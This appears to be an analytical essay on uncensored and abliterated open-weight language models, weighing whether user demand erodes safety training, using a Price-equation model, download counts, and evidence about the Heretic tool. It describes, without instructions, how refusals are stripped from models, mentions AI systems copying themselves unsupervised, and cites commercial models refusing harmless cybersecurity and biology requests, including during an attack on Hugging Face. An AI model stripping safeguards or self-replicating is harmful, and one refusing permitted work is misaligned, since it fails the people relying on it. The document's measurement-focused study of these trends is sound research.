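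But people with different purposes can share a preference. Owners of sheepdogs and lapdogs wanted different animals, yet neither wanted a dog that bit them. Similarly, a novelist, a penetration tester and a fraudster want different things from a model, but removing refusals serves all of them. The variety Boudry points to makes it less likely that users will jointly breed a power-hungry AI, since hardly anyone wants one, but it does much less to protect refusals.

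Demand from some people protects safety-trained models. A school that sets up a homework assistant will probably prefer a model that declines to write pornography, and so will most companies that offer a chatbot to customers. If there are many such deployers, safety-trained and uncensored models could coexist indefinitely, each common in its own setting.

Müller and colleagues also argue that selection continues after a developer has finished with a model. Even if firms select for docility, platforms may later favour models that evade filters, and attackers may favour models that are good at attacking. Boudry concedes this and objects only to calling it blind natural selection, because the harm comes from human intentions, as it did when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but it doesn't help the people harmed, who had no part in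 the selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that this was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He accepts that breeding this way carries some risk, and Boudry and Friederich give the example of crops such as potatoes that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Similarly, someone who downloads an uncensored model can find out with a few questions whether it still refuses, but not whether the alteration also made it less accurate or more willing to flatter.

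Müller and colleagues add that utility trades off against controllability. Removing refusals gives the user more control over the model and the developer less, so whether it counts as a gain or a loss in controllability depends on whose control is meant.

All of them agree that AI systems that copied themselves without human supervision would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. Whether this danger is close or remote is a separate question from whether users are now selecting against refusals.

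### Choosing and editing in the Price equation

Demand can act through either term of the Price equation. People can copy existing uncensored models more often than refusing ones, which is selection, or alter refusing models as they copy them, which is transmission change. To derive the equation, weight each model's copies, which have the trait value $z + \Delta z$, by their number $w$, and subtract the old refusing share from the new one:

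$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big(w(z+\Delta z)\big)}{\bar w} - \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{E}(wz)-\bar w\,\bar z}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The numerator $\mathrm{E}(wz)-\bar w\,\bar z$ is the covariance of $w$ and $z$, so the first fraction on the right is the selection term and the second is the transmission term.

Take 100 models, of which 90 refuse and 10 do not, and suppose that the copies people make replace them in the next round. If people copy the 10 uncensored models 1.5 times each on average and the others once, the next round has 90 refusing models out of 105, or 85.7 percent. The average number of copies is 1.05, so the selection term is

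$$\frac{0.90 - 1.05 \times 0.90}{1.05} = \frac{-0.045}{1.05} \approx -0.043$$

and the transmission term is zero, because every copy behaves like its original. Now suppose instead that people copy every model once but edit 5 percent of the refusing models' copies so that they no longer refuse. The refusing share falls to 85.5 percent. The selection term is zero, because people copy both kinds equally, and the transmission term is 0.90 × (−0.05), or −0.045. If both things happen at once, the share falls to 81.4 percent, and each accounts for half of the fall.

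| What people do | Refusing models in the next round | Refusing share | Selection | Transmission change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy uncensored models 1.5 times, refusing models once | 90 of 105 | 85.7% | −4.3 points | 0 |
| Copy every model once, edit 5% of refusing models' copies | 85.5 of 100 | 85.5% | 0 | −4.5 points |
| Both | 85.5 of 105 | 81.4% | −4.3 points | −4.3 points |

After one round, selection and editing have almost the same effect. After ten rounds at the same rates, selection alone would reduce the refusing share to about 14 percent, and editing alone would reduce it to about 54 percent. Selection speeds up as uncensored models become common, and removes about 10 percentage points a round when refusing and uncensored models are equally numerous. Editing slows down because each round it removes 5 percent of a smaller refusing share. Real rates would not stay constant for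 ten rounds, but the difference matters when extrapolating from a short run of data.

Selection also requires variation among copies. When a developer releases a new model, every copy refuses at first, and demand cannot change the share that refuse until somebody edits one. Each new release therefore begins with transmission change, and selection can follow once an uncensored version exists.

Someone who wants an uncensored model can add to selection by downloading a ready-made one, or to transmission change by running an editing program at home. But neither term proves demand. Transmission change can increase because a new program makes editing easier, even if no more people want uncensored models than before, or because a producer alters hundreds of models that almost nobody downloads. The selection term can also mislead, since uncensored models might get more copies because producers tend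 to pick small models, which run on ordinary computers. The covariance would then be negative even if no user cared about refusals. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a more precise version of Lewontin's conditions, based on Godfrey-Smith, which requires the trait itself to be part of the reason for the difference in copying. Checking this would require comparing each uncensored model with its own original, or at least with originals of similar size, age and quality.

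This form of the equation also leaves out models that have no parent in the population. Suppose that after the round of selection in the example, developers release 45 new models that refuse. Then 135 of the 150 models refuse, and the share is back at 90 percent, although users favour uncensored models as much as before. The share of refusing models can therefore hold steady despite strong selection against refusal, as long as developers keep adding new models that refuse.

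### What each view predicts

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to use in regulation until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The dispute over uncensored models has the same problem, because nearly any pattern of downloads can be described as selection, domestication or freedom. It therefore helps to state in advance what we would expect to see under each view.

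Hartford and Weidmann hold the user-control view, which is that people are entitled to decide what the models on their own machines refuse. The erosion view, based on Hendrycks's argument, is that demand is wearing away safety training. The tool view, based on the domestication argument, is that people are only shaping a tool to their needs. None of the people named here has made all of the predictions below, but the predictions follow fairly naturally from these views.

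| | User-control view | Erosion view | Tool view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | No particular level | People prefer uncensored copies to the originals, and their share rises | Uncensored copies are popular for certain uses, and originals elsewhere |
| Cause of growth | Frustration with developers' restrictions | Widespread demand for models that comply | Specific needs that ordinary models don't meet |
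| Traits lost | Refusals and the developer's political slant | Refusals, then other safety traits that get in users' way | Only traits that users find unhelpful |
| Inheritance | Each owner can keep or undo the change | The loss accumulates and reaches developers' new releases | The loss stays among the altered model's descendants |
| Countermeasures | Restrictions mainly burden honest users | Partial measures favour the copies that escape them | Better-judged refusals reduce demand, and rules can redirect it |

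The user-control view is mostly a claim about rights, so almost no finding about popularity could refute it. Even if only a thousand people wanted uncensored models, Hartford could still say that those people own their computers. Evidence on popularity matters much more to the other two views. The erosion view would be hard to defend if people rarely chose an uncensored copy when the original was equally easy to get, and so would the tool view if uncensored copies displaced originals even for work that hardly ever triggers refusals, such as ordinary programming.

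The two views explain the growth in uncensored models differently. If the erosion view is right, downloads or copies per uncensored model should not fall relative to those of comparable originals as more uncensored models appear. If the number of uncensored models grows much faster than their use, easier editing is the more likely explanation. If the tool view is right, growth should follow particular complaints. For instance, demand from biologists should fall when a developer's models stop refusing harmless biology questions, but demand from people who want erotic fiction should not.

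The views differ most sharply over which traits disappear. If users select against anything that gets in the way of an answer, then warnings, expressions of doubt and unwelcome corrections are also at risk. On the tool view, many of these should survive, because most people want a model that points out errors in their code. A clumsy alteration may also damage traits that nobody meant to remove. That would be a reason to worry about uncensored models, but not evidence that users wanted the damage. If users noticed it, selection would work against the damaged copies.

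Both sides agree that a repackaged copy of an uncensored model inherits its lack of refusals, but they disagree about new releases. Under the full erosion view, developers' next models will also refuse less, whereas under the tool view, each new release will still come with refusals that producers of uncensored versions have to remove again.

Boudry approvingly quotes a warning from Müller and colleagues that imperfect control of an evolving system selects for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen on a model-sharing site without the models doing anything. If Hugging Face removed every entry with "uncensored" in its name, the uncensored models left would be those whose producers had called them something else, and other producers would soon do the same. On the erosion view, partial bans will therefore change labels and locations more than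 use. The tool view gives more hope for measures that change what people want, such as reducing needless refusals, or that hold producers and hosts responsible for harm. It gives less reason for optimism about people who want a model for fraud, because better judgement about when to refuse won't satisfy them.

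## How widely uncensored models are used compared with the originals

The erosion view and the tool view both make predictions about how much people use uncensored models, but most published figures show how many such models exist. Four counts for Hugging Face have appeared since August 2025, with totals from about 6,000 to about 12,000. They differ mainly in how they define "uncensored" and whether they count a compressed copy as a separate model.

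### Four counts of uncensored models

Some uncensored models aren't described as uncensored. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for these by tracing links between models and datasets. A model's Hugging Face page may not mention refusals, but it often names the model it came from and the data used to retrain it. If that data is a known collection of toxic answers, the model is probably uncensored. Lin and colleagues built a graph of these links among 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, and used these to train a classifier that judged each remaining model partly by its neighbours in the graph. As of July 2025, the classifier had identified 11,598 models as uncensored.

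The classifier correctly classified 98.9 percent of the labelled models, compared with 74.2 percent for keyword matching. But the labelled models were easy cases. The uncensored ones came from a directory of uncensored models or were tagged as uncensored, and the safety-trained ones came from official organisations whose descriptions mentioned safety work. A developer's own release that never had safety training does not fit well into either group.

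Mistral-7B-v0.1 is such a release. It is a base model from the French company Mistral, without moderation of any kind, and has the most downloads on the list, at 20.0 million. Lin and colleagues include it because they call any model without proper safeguards uncensored. But it had no refusals to remove, so its popularity is not evidence that anyone rejected safety training. The same is true of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, early models from the research group EleutherAI. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million, and seven releases by Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 73 million of these, or 40 percent.

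The classifier also made plain mistakes, such as labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored because its description warns of risky outputs, as many descriptions of safety-trained models do. Lin and colleagues then tested 84 of the models identified as uncensored and report that all of them were. However, they chose 12 models made by each of four uncensoring methods and added the models these came from, so the sample does not have the same mix as the full list. We therefore can't use it to estimate how many of the 11,598 models were listed by mistake.

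For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used the simpler method of searching names, tags and descriptions on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "roleplay". As of 9 September 2025, he found 8,608 language-model repositories (entries that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. They made up about 0.4 percent of the more than 2 million models on the site. He notes that he may have missed models whose makers used other words. He may also have included models that don't belong, since the search would match a model described as resistant to jailbreaks, and a role-play model may refuse as often as the model it came from.

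10a Labs had a similar problem but tried to filter its results. It searched for 55 terms, some of them in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 percent as irrelevant, leaving the 3,471 directly uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies mentioned earlier, along with 547 merges and some datasets. No human checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure how often GPT-5 was wrong or how many uncensored models the search had missed. The data run from January 2024, too late to include Hartford's first models, to March 2026. More than 40 percent of the directly uncensored models date from after October 2025, too late for either of the 2025 studies.

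The least documented count appeared in a May 2026 NPR article, which reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR credits NCITE, the research consortium where Hunter works, with finding that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored in other ways. The article does not make clear whether NCITE also produced the count, or how the models were counted. The 6,000 probably include repackaged copies, since 10a Labs had found only 3,471 directly uncensored models of every kind two months earlier. In July 2025 Lin and colleagues, who counted compressed copies separately, found 548 abliterated models.

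| Count | Data up to | Altered models | Repackaged copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | About 2,950 | 8,647 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 4,018, including merges | 8,164 | 12,182 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | Over 6,000, abliterated only |

Excluding repackaged copies, the two most detailed studies find roughly 3,000 and 4,000 altered models. They agree less closely than these figures suggest, because their periods overlap by only 18 months and Lin and colleagues include releases that nobody altered. Hugging Face's own labels don't establish the number either, since only 1,916 of the 11,598 models carried its warning that they are not for all audiences.

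### Thousands of uncensored models against one original

Most of these models have very few users. About 8 percent of the models on Lin and colleagues' list had more than 10,000 downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts received 60.6 percent of all downloads, and 20 accounts received 85.8 percent. (His abstract, which 10a Labs repeats, says the top 5 percent of accounts instead of the top five.) The other 1,283 accounts shared about 6 million downloads, an average of fewer than 5,000 each. A producer who uploads a hundred models may therefore greatly increase the number of models available while adding almost nothing to their use.

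Altogether, Sokhansanj's collection had 43,066,092 downloads. Figures were missing for 837 of the 8,608 repositories, so the mean for the others is

$$\frac{43{,}066{,}092}{8{,}608-837} \approx 5{,}542.$$

When these data were collected, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads. That was nearly nine-tenths of the combined total for the thousands of uncensored models in the collection, and about 6,900 times their average. If each of the 837 missing repositories had the average number of downloads, the collection's total would rise only to about 47.7 million.

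This is good evidence that uncensored models had not displaced originals by September 2025. If most people who run open-weight models had switched to uncensored copies, one original could hardly have kept pace with the whole collection. But the comparison is weak evidence about what people prefer when they have a choice, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is an unusually popular original. Most originals, like the average uncensored model, are much less popular.

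*Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study under review, provides a better benchmark for the average. It covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, or about 2,600 downloads per model. These figures exclude repeat downloads by the same user on the same day and models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Sokhansanj's mean of 5,542 for uncensored models includes repeat downloads, so we can't conclude that they are twice as popular as other models. But the average uncensored model does not seem to be exceptionally unpopular for a model on Hugging Face.

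The same study allows a rough estimate of the overall share. Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads are about 2 percent of 2.2 billion. Lin and colleagues' list, without the seven releases by Mistral and EleutherAI, gives about 107 million, or 5 percent. Repeat downloads inflate both percentages, because the uncensored totals include them and the 2.2 billion does not. But the 2.2 billion also includes image generators and models that sort or compare texts, which nobody uses for conversation, so the share among chat models might be several times larger. Uncensored models would still be in the minority, but 2 percent is a poor estimate of how many people choose them.

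The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also understates the gap, because it leaves out some of the original's downloads. Sokhansanj's total includes copies repackaged by other accounts, whereas the 38.4 million covers only downloads from Alibaba's own repository. People who run a model at home often get a compressed copy from someone else. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account, which repackages models for a program that runs them locally, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for Alibaba's Qwen account.

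Sokhansanj's figures by file format are harder to trust. He reports that compressed versions receive only about 10 percent of downloads, and infers that users prefer models at full or nearly full precision. He counts 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF files, but the most downloaded account in his data had over 9.2 million, and all seven of its models that he tested were GGUF files. Both totals can be right only if they cover different periods or if most of that account's downloads were of files in other formats.

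Producers and redistributors download full-size files to alter, merge or compress them, while someone who wants to chat on a laptop usually needs a compressed copy. If most of the 43.1 million downloads really were of full-size files, a larger share would come from people who make models rather than just use them.

### Comparing uncensored models with their own originals

To find out which models people prefer, we would need to compare an uncensored model with its original over the same months, using the same counting rule. The two should be the same size, so that they run on the same hardware, and the counts should include repackaged copies of both. None of the four counts was designed for this comparison.

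One pair that comes close is DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version, which appeared in February 2025, a month after the original. The models are the same size, and both are far too large to run on an ordinary computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek-R1 had 2.8 percent of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, more than any other model. R1 1776 is not in the top ten, and the tenth model had 0.8 percent, so R1 1776's share was no higher than that. Allowing for rounding, people downloaded the original at least three times as often.

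The true gap may be much larger, since this calculation gives only a minimum. The original also had an extra month, when DeepSeek-R1 was making headlines around the world. The case is still informative because R1 1776 had advantages that most uncensored models lack. A well-known company published it, and hardly any Western user wants to keep the Chinese political censorship that the company removed. If users strongly preferred any model with fewer refusals, R1 1776 should have done well. But most users may never have asked DeepSeek-R1 a political question, and so would have had little reason to switch. This fits the tool view better than the erosion view, though one pair of models isn't conclusive, and R1 1776 isn't evidence of how much demand there is for models that will help with fraud or erotica.

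A more typical candidate is Huihui's abliterated version of Qwen3.5-27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters. It had about 216,000 downloads in mid-2026, or 39 times the mean in Sokhansanj's collection. But Hugging Face publishes downloads both for the last month and since release, and it is unclear which of these the 216,000 refers to. The model is far more popular if the figure is monthly.

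What the figure implies about users' preferences depends on how many downloads Alibaba's own version had in the same period. To take two invented numbers, Huihui's copy would have 18 percent of the pair's combined downloads if the original had 1 million, but only 2 percent if it had 10 million. The original would be well ahead in both cases, but 18 percent for just one of several uncensored versions would suggest that a sizeable minority of users wants fewer refusals, while 2 percent would suggest that few do. A full comparison would also have to add other producers' uncensored versions and repackaged uncensored copies to Huihui's total, and ordinary repackaged copies to Alibaba's.

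There is also no reliable trend from one release to the next. In Lin and colleagues' data, the number of new uncensored models on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Sokhansanj also found growth, which was fastest in late 2024 and had slowed by the summer of 2025. But these are counts of uploads, so they don't show whether the uncensored share of downloads rose or fell.

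Changes in which models people alter are also a poor guide to demand. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen made up 16.6 percent of Sokhansanj's collection before March 2025 and 32.1 percent from then on, while those based on Google's Gemma rose from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. Qwen was becoming more popular in general, so its share could have risen without any change in the proportion of Qwen users who wanted an uncensored version. Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent although new versions kept appearing. Sokhansanj suspects that Phi's refusals are harder to remove, in which case the fall would reflect limited supply rather than lower demand.

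Someone could measure the trend with data that already exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* combines weekly download histories with records of which model each derivative came from. A researcher could take successive releases from one family, such as Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and work out for each

$$s = \frac{U}{U+O},$$

where $U$ is the number of downloads of uncensored versions, with their repackaged copies, in the first six months after the original's release, and $O$ is the same for the original and its ordinary copies. If $s$ rose from release to release, the erosion view would gain support. A constant $s$ of 5 percent would fit the tool view better, even if the number of uncensored models had increased tenfold. The researcher would have to allow for the time producers need to make an uncensored version, because a faster tool gives that version more weeks in which to collect downloads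 and so raises $s$ even when preferences stay the same.

### Downloads are not users

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, because a model may consist of many files and counting them all would inflate the total. The site counts repeat downloads by the same user each time, even when an unattended program makes them.

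The rule also varies by file type. For many models the site counts requests for a small configuration file. For GGUF models it counts each GGUF file, according to an answer in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*. A repackaged copy often includes a separate file for each of several degrees of compression, so a person who copies the whole repository can add several downloads at once. Someone who fetches only the weights of an ordinary model, without its configuration file, may add none. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection contain GGUF files, so counting each file separately probably inflates the figures for uncensored models more than those for developers' own releases.

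Automated downloads inflate the figures for originals, especially old and well-known ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models on servers, whose developers' routine tests automatically download a small Meta model that few people use. Cloud machines probably also re-download a standard model such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more often than a hobbyist's uncensored version, which someone may download once and use at home for a year.

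Lin and colleagues' lists of the most popular models provide some evidence of this difference. Hugging Face account holders can "like" a model, but automated downloads do not add likes. R1 1776 had 2,167 likes but was not among the ten most downloaded models, so it had fewer than 2.56 million downloads and at least one like for every 1,180 downloads. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had about one like for every 5,100. Likes are an imperfect measure, since people may like a model because they approve of the cause behind it. But the contrast is what we would expect if the downloads of standard models included more automated traffic and fewer interested people.

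People also use models without downloading them, because a company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. Download counts therefore miss much of the use of originals such as Llama and DeepSeek, which many cloud services offer. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available in October 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The number of models in a catalogue does not measure use, but this count suggests that hosting adds more to the use of originals than to the use of uncensored models.

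Download counts can still miss a lot of uncensored use through hosted services. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service in Lin and colleagues' study, ran two Dolphin models under other names and had over 14,000 active users on its Discord server, all of whom could have relied on a handful of downloads. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web services, mostly for erotic role-play, used models on their uncensored list. In 71 percent of these services, customers could also choose a safety-trained or closed model, so even businesses that attract customers by promising no censorship often find it worthwhile to offer both kinds.

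Nobody can add up use across sites either. A third of the models on Lin and colleagues' list were also available on at least one of five other sharing sites, including China's ModelScope. Leaving out Ollama probably creates a larger gap in the count. 10a Labs found that 43 percent of the software projects using or recommending uncensored models mentioned Ollama, while 14 percent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ollama's library also offers the original models, so we can't count all its users as users of uncensored ones.

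Access rules may push in the opposite direction. Some developers make people log in and accept conditions before downloading an original model. Third parties who publish altered versions often don't, as Sokhansanj points out. A user might therefore download an uncensored copy just to avoid these steps, and the download would look like a preference for fewer refusals.

In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users report that Hugging Face's all-time download counts sometimes fall from one day to the next. A true total of past downloads can't fall, so Hugging Face has presumably been revising its figures. A comparison between two models is therefore more reliable when both counts come from the same day.

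These errors bias the comparison in opposite directions and do not cancel out exactly. Automated traffic can make uncensored models look less popular than they are. For example, if an original has ten times as many downloads as its uncensored copy, but averages ten downloads per user while the copy averages two, the original has only twice as many users. Hosted use and ordinary repackaged copies have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured downloads per user for either kind of model, so the size of the gap in users remains uncertain.

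Most of these problems affect the comparison between R1 1776 and DeepSeek-R1 less. The download data for both models count each user at most once a day, and because both need large servers, their users probably download them in similar ways. For R1 1776 to have had as many users as DeepSeek-R1, each DeepSeek-R1 user would have had to download the model on at least three times as many days as each R1 1776 user. That is possible, since more companies probably built services on DeepSeek-R1 because it is better known, but those services would also have brought it many users who never downloaded anything.

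## Whether demand or easier tools explain the growth

The number of uncensored models on Hugging Face could have grown because more people want them or because they have become easier to make. These explanations overlap, since people won't use even a very easy tool unless they want what it makes. But they have different implications for the erosion view. If the models only became easier to make, the growth may reflect demand that has existed since Hartford's first releases, and users may not have turned any further against refusals.

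### Production before and after Heretic

Removing a model's safety training became much easier in November 2025. Weidmann had just published Heretic, his abliteration program, and 10a Labs found 132 models made with it that month, after none in October. Until then, producers had needed to know a good deal about how language models work internally. The computing was already cheap. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. So Heretic mainly reduced the expertise required. In *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation syndicated in The Irish Times, reporters used Heretic on one of Meta's Llama models and finished in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware.

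Heretic's release is a natural experiment because it changed one possible cause at a known time and left the others roughly as they were. Users had no obvious reason to become more annoyed by refusals that month. If production of uncensored models jumped right afterwards, the easier tool is a more likely cause than a change in what people want.

Production did jump. The table gives figures from 10a Labs, or simple arithmetic on them, and leaves out repackaged copies.

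| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New uncensored models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Labelled as made with Heretic | 0 | About 186 |
| Made in other ways, or unlabelled | About 89 | About 152 |
| New producers a month | About 29 | About 92 |

Heretic accounted for 55.5 percent of the models published in November and 54 percent of those published in the first months of 2026. Monthly production rose by about 249 models, and models labelled as made with Heretic account for three-quarters of that rise. The share of the rise that Heretic caused could be higher, because 38 percent of all uncensored models in the data have no label identifying the tool. It could also be lower, because some of Heretic's users would otherwise have used an older method.

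The comparison's starting figure of 89 is a weak baseline because it is an average over 22 months, and production may have been well above it by October 2025. Lin and colleagues counted 872 new uncensored models, including repackaged copies, in March 2025, while 10a Labs puts the peak in early 2026 at 879 to 1,077 uploads a month. The two studies define "uncensored" differently, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that total supply quadrupled. Developers also kept releasing new open-weight models, which gave producers more models to alter.

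Most of the Heretic models seem to have added to the output of older methods rather than replaced it. In November, producers still published about 106 models without a Heretic label, slightly more than the earlier average, and that number should have fallen if Heretic had only replaced older methods. This inference holds only if October was a fairly typical month.

Heretic also drew in more producers. Their number rose from roughly 640 to 1,055, with accounts joining about three times as fast as before. About 49 percent of Heretic's users published one uncensored model and stopped, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used retraining methods. One account used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days. It's unlikely that users were asking for each of these. When making another model takes a few minutes, a producer can publish it in case somebody wants it.

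### Whether use kept up with production

If easier production is the main cause, the number of models should have grown faster than people's use of them. Repackaged copies are a rough measure of use, because redistributors make at least some of them in response to requests. Over the whole period, each uncensored model had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies. Subtracting 338 new models a month from total uploads in the peak months of early 2026 leaves about 540 to 740 other uploads a month, or 1.6 to 2.2 per new model, and some of those were merges. Redistributors therefore seem not to have kept pace with producers. Part of the shortfall may be delay, since the data end in early March and would miss an April copy of a February model. Redistributors may also have reached the limit of what they could process.

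Download counts are less clear evidence. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with Heretic and had downloaded such models 13 million times, according to The Irish Times. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, against about 5,500 in Sokhansanj's older collection. But the Heretic models were at most about six months old in May 2026, so people had had less time to download them. The number of models is also hard to reconcile with the 10a Labs data, which imply only about 840 Heretic models by early March. Production may have sped up again in the spring, or Weidmann may have counted repackaged copies.

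These figures come from someone with an interest in Heretic's success. If they are roughly right, people downloaded at least some of the models that Heretic's users uploaded to Hugging Face. Even if nine in ten downloads were repeats or automated requests, more than a million would remain over about half a year. Easier tools seem to have met a real demand for such models, which may have existed for years.

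### Applications, Ollama and Dolphin

Software projects that use uncensored models are better evidence of use, because a programmer has to choose a model and build something around it. About 30 new projects appeared on GitHub each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic was released, so Heretic cannot have started the acceleration.

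10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, which had become a convenient way to install a model in a single step. Ollama is also an easier tool, but it helps people who use models, not those who make them. The evidence for its effect is weaker than the evidence about Heretic, because Ollama improved gradually and there is no clear before and after to compare. Open-weight models were also getting better in the same period, and AI coding assistants were making small applications much easier to write, so projects built on original models probably multiplied too. If those projects also grew fivefold, programmers' preference for uncensored models did not change.

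Most of these projects are very small. GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each.

Convenience explains much of Dolphin's popularity with programmers. Of the projects, 499, or 30 percent, use its models. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Ollama's library offering Dolphin by default, and also to the output of Dolphin's creator, who has published 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, including repackaged copies. A programmer looking for an uncensored model in Ollama's library will find Dolphin and may not search elsewhere.

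Companies that run web services choose differently. Among the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues studied, 18 used MythoMax, a model popular for role-play and storytelling, while only six used the most common version of Dolphin. When a service offered erotica or hacking help, the operator had picked a model whose description closely matched that purpose about 85 percent of the time. A business with paying customers has more reason to compare models than a hobbyist does, and it can run any of them on its own servers. If Dolphin were the uncensored model people like best, it should have appeared in more of these applications.

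Convenience explains why a programmer uses Dolphin instead of another uncensored model, but not why they chose it over the original models, which are just as easy to install from the same library. Some presumably wanted fewer refusals. Others may have followed a tutorial that named Dolphin or liked it for coding. 10a Labs also counted projects that only recommend an uncensored model. Still, the project count is better evidence of preference than a count of uploads, because the two kinds of model were about equally easy to get. Measuring how strong the preference is would require counting the projects that use the original models, which 10a Labs did not set out to do.

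Models from the producer Huihui power only 109 projects, but those projects have 4,264 stars, or about 39 each, compared with about five each for all the others. 10a Labs suggests that Huihui's models appeal to developers of more visible projects, particularly Chinese-language chat applications. A few very popular projects could account for most of those stars, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat Dolphin's 30 percent of projects as 30 percent of use.

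### People who ask and people who pay

Some users have asked for uncensored models directly. The largest redistributor, which made 36 percent of the repackaged copies, runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. A request takes a little effort and names a particular model, so it is better evidence that someone wants that model than an automated download is. However, some of the discussions may not be requests or may not concern uncensored models. Producers can also request smaller versions of their own models, and those requests aren't evidence that other people want them.

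Payment is stronger evidence of demand. Lin and colleagues found that 37 of the 52 web applications charged their users, half through subscriptions and half by selling credits. On the Discord server of Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, 183 accounts had mentioned paying for a membership since September 2023. That is a minimum, since most customers have no reason to mention it. Memberships cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month.

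It is less clear what customers are paying for. Muah.AI's more expensive memberships add voice calls and access to more powerful models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, none of which is uncensored. Across the web applications, operators charged for 59 percent of the uncensored models they offered, 64 percent of the safety-trained open-weight models and 87 percent of the closed ones. If customers would pay extra for a model just because it does not refuse, operators would probably charge for uncensored models more often than for other open-weight models, but they charge slightly less often. Customers may be paying mainly for the characters, the convenience or the quality of the writing, though an erotic role-play service would presumably lose most of its customers if its models refused to write erotica.

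Besides charging for models that hobbyists made, Venice.ai hired Dolphin's creator to build an uncensored one from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. Venice reports that the result refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Hobbyists then made 73 repackaged copies, about 30 times the average for an uncensored model. 10a Labs found 77 GitHub projects that use either this model or Venice's service, including coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Venice charges $0.20 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input for its standard uncensored model and $0.50 for a role-play version. It also sells access to a Z.ai model that someone altered with Heretic, a free tool made by a hobbyist.

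Abliteration.ai sells little besides access to uncensored models. It started in 2025 and was offering paid access by January 2026, when its founder explained its purpose on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. He complained that refusals by the large providers are unpredictable, because the same request can succeed with one model and fail with another, or fail after a small change of wording. In September 2026 the company launched a model based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which customers can use through a web browser or connect to their own software, according to SC Media. Other altered versions of GLM-5.3 were already free to download, so the company is mostly selling the hosting. Its slogan is AI that "doesn't say no", but a spokesperson told Gizmodo for *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual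 abuse or self-harm, which suggests that the company finds some refusals worth keeping.

Gizmodo thinks Abliteration.ai is aiming at developers annoyed with cautious providers, especially Anthropic. After June 2026, many customers complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. These complaints are a plausible source of new demand, and they began after the 10a Labs data end. But dissatisfied customers can also switch to a less cautious model that hasn't been uncensored. When an attacker broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a commercial model refused to help the company's defenders, so they turned to GLM 5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). They seem to have solved their problem with Z.ai's original release. Abliteration.ai's launch shows only that its founders expect customers,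 and some of those customers may find, as Hugging Face did, that the original version of a less cautious model is enough.

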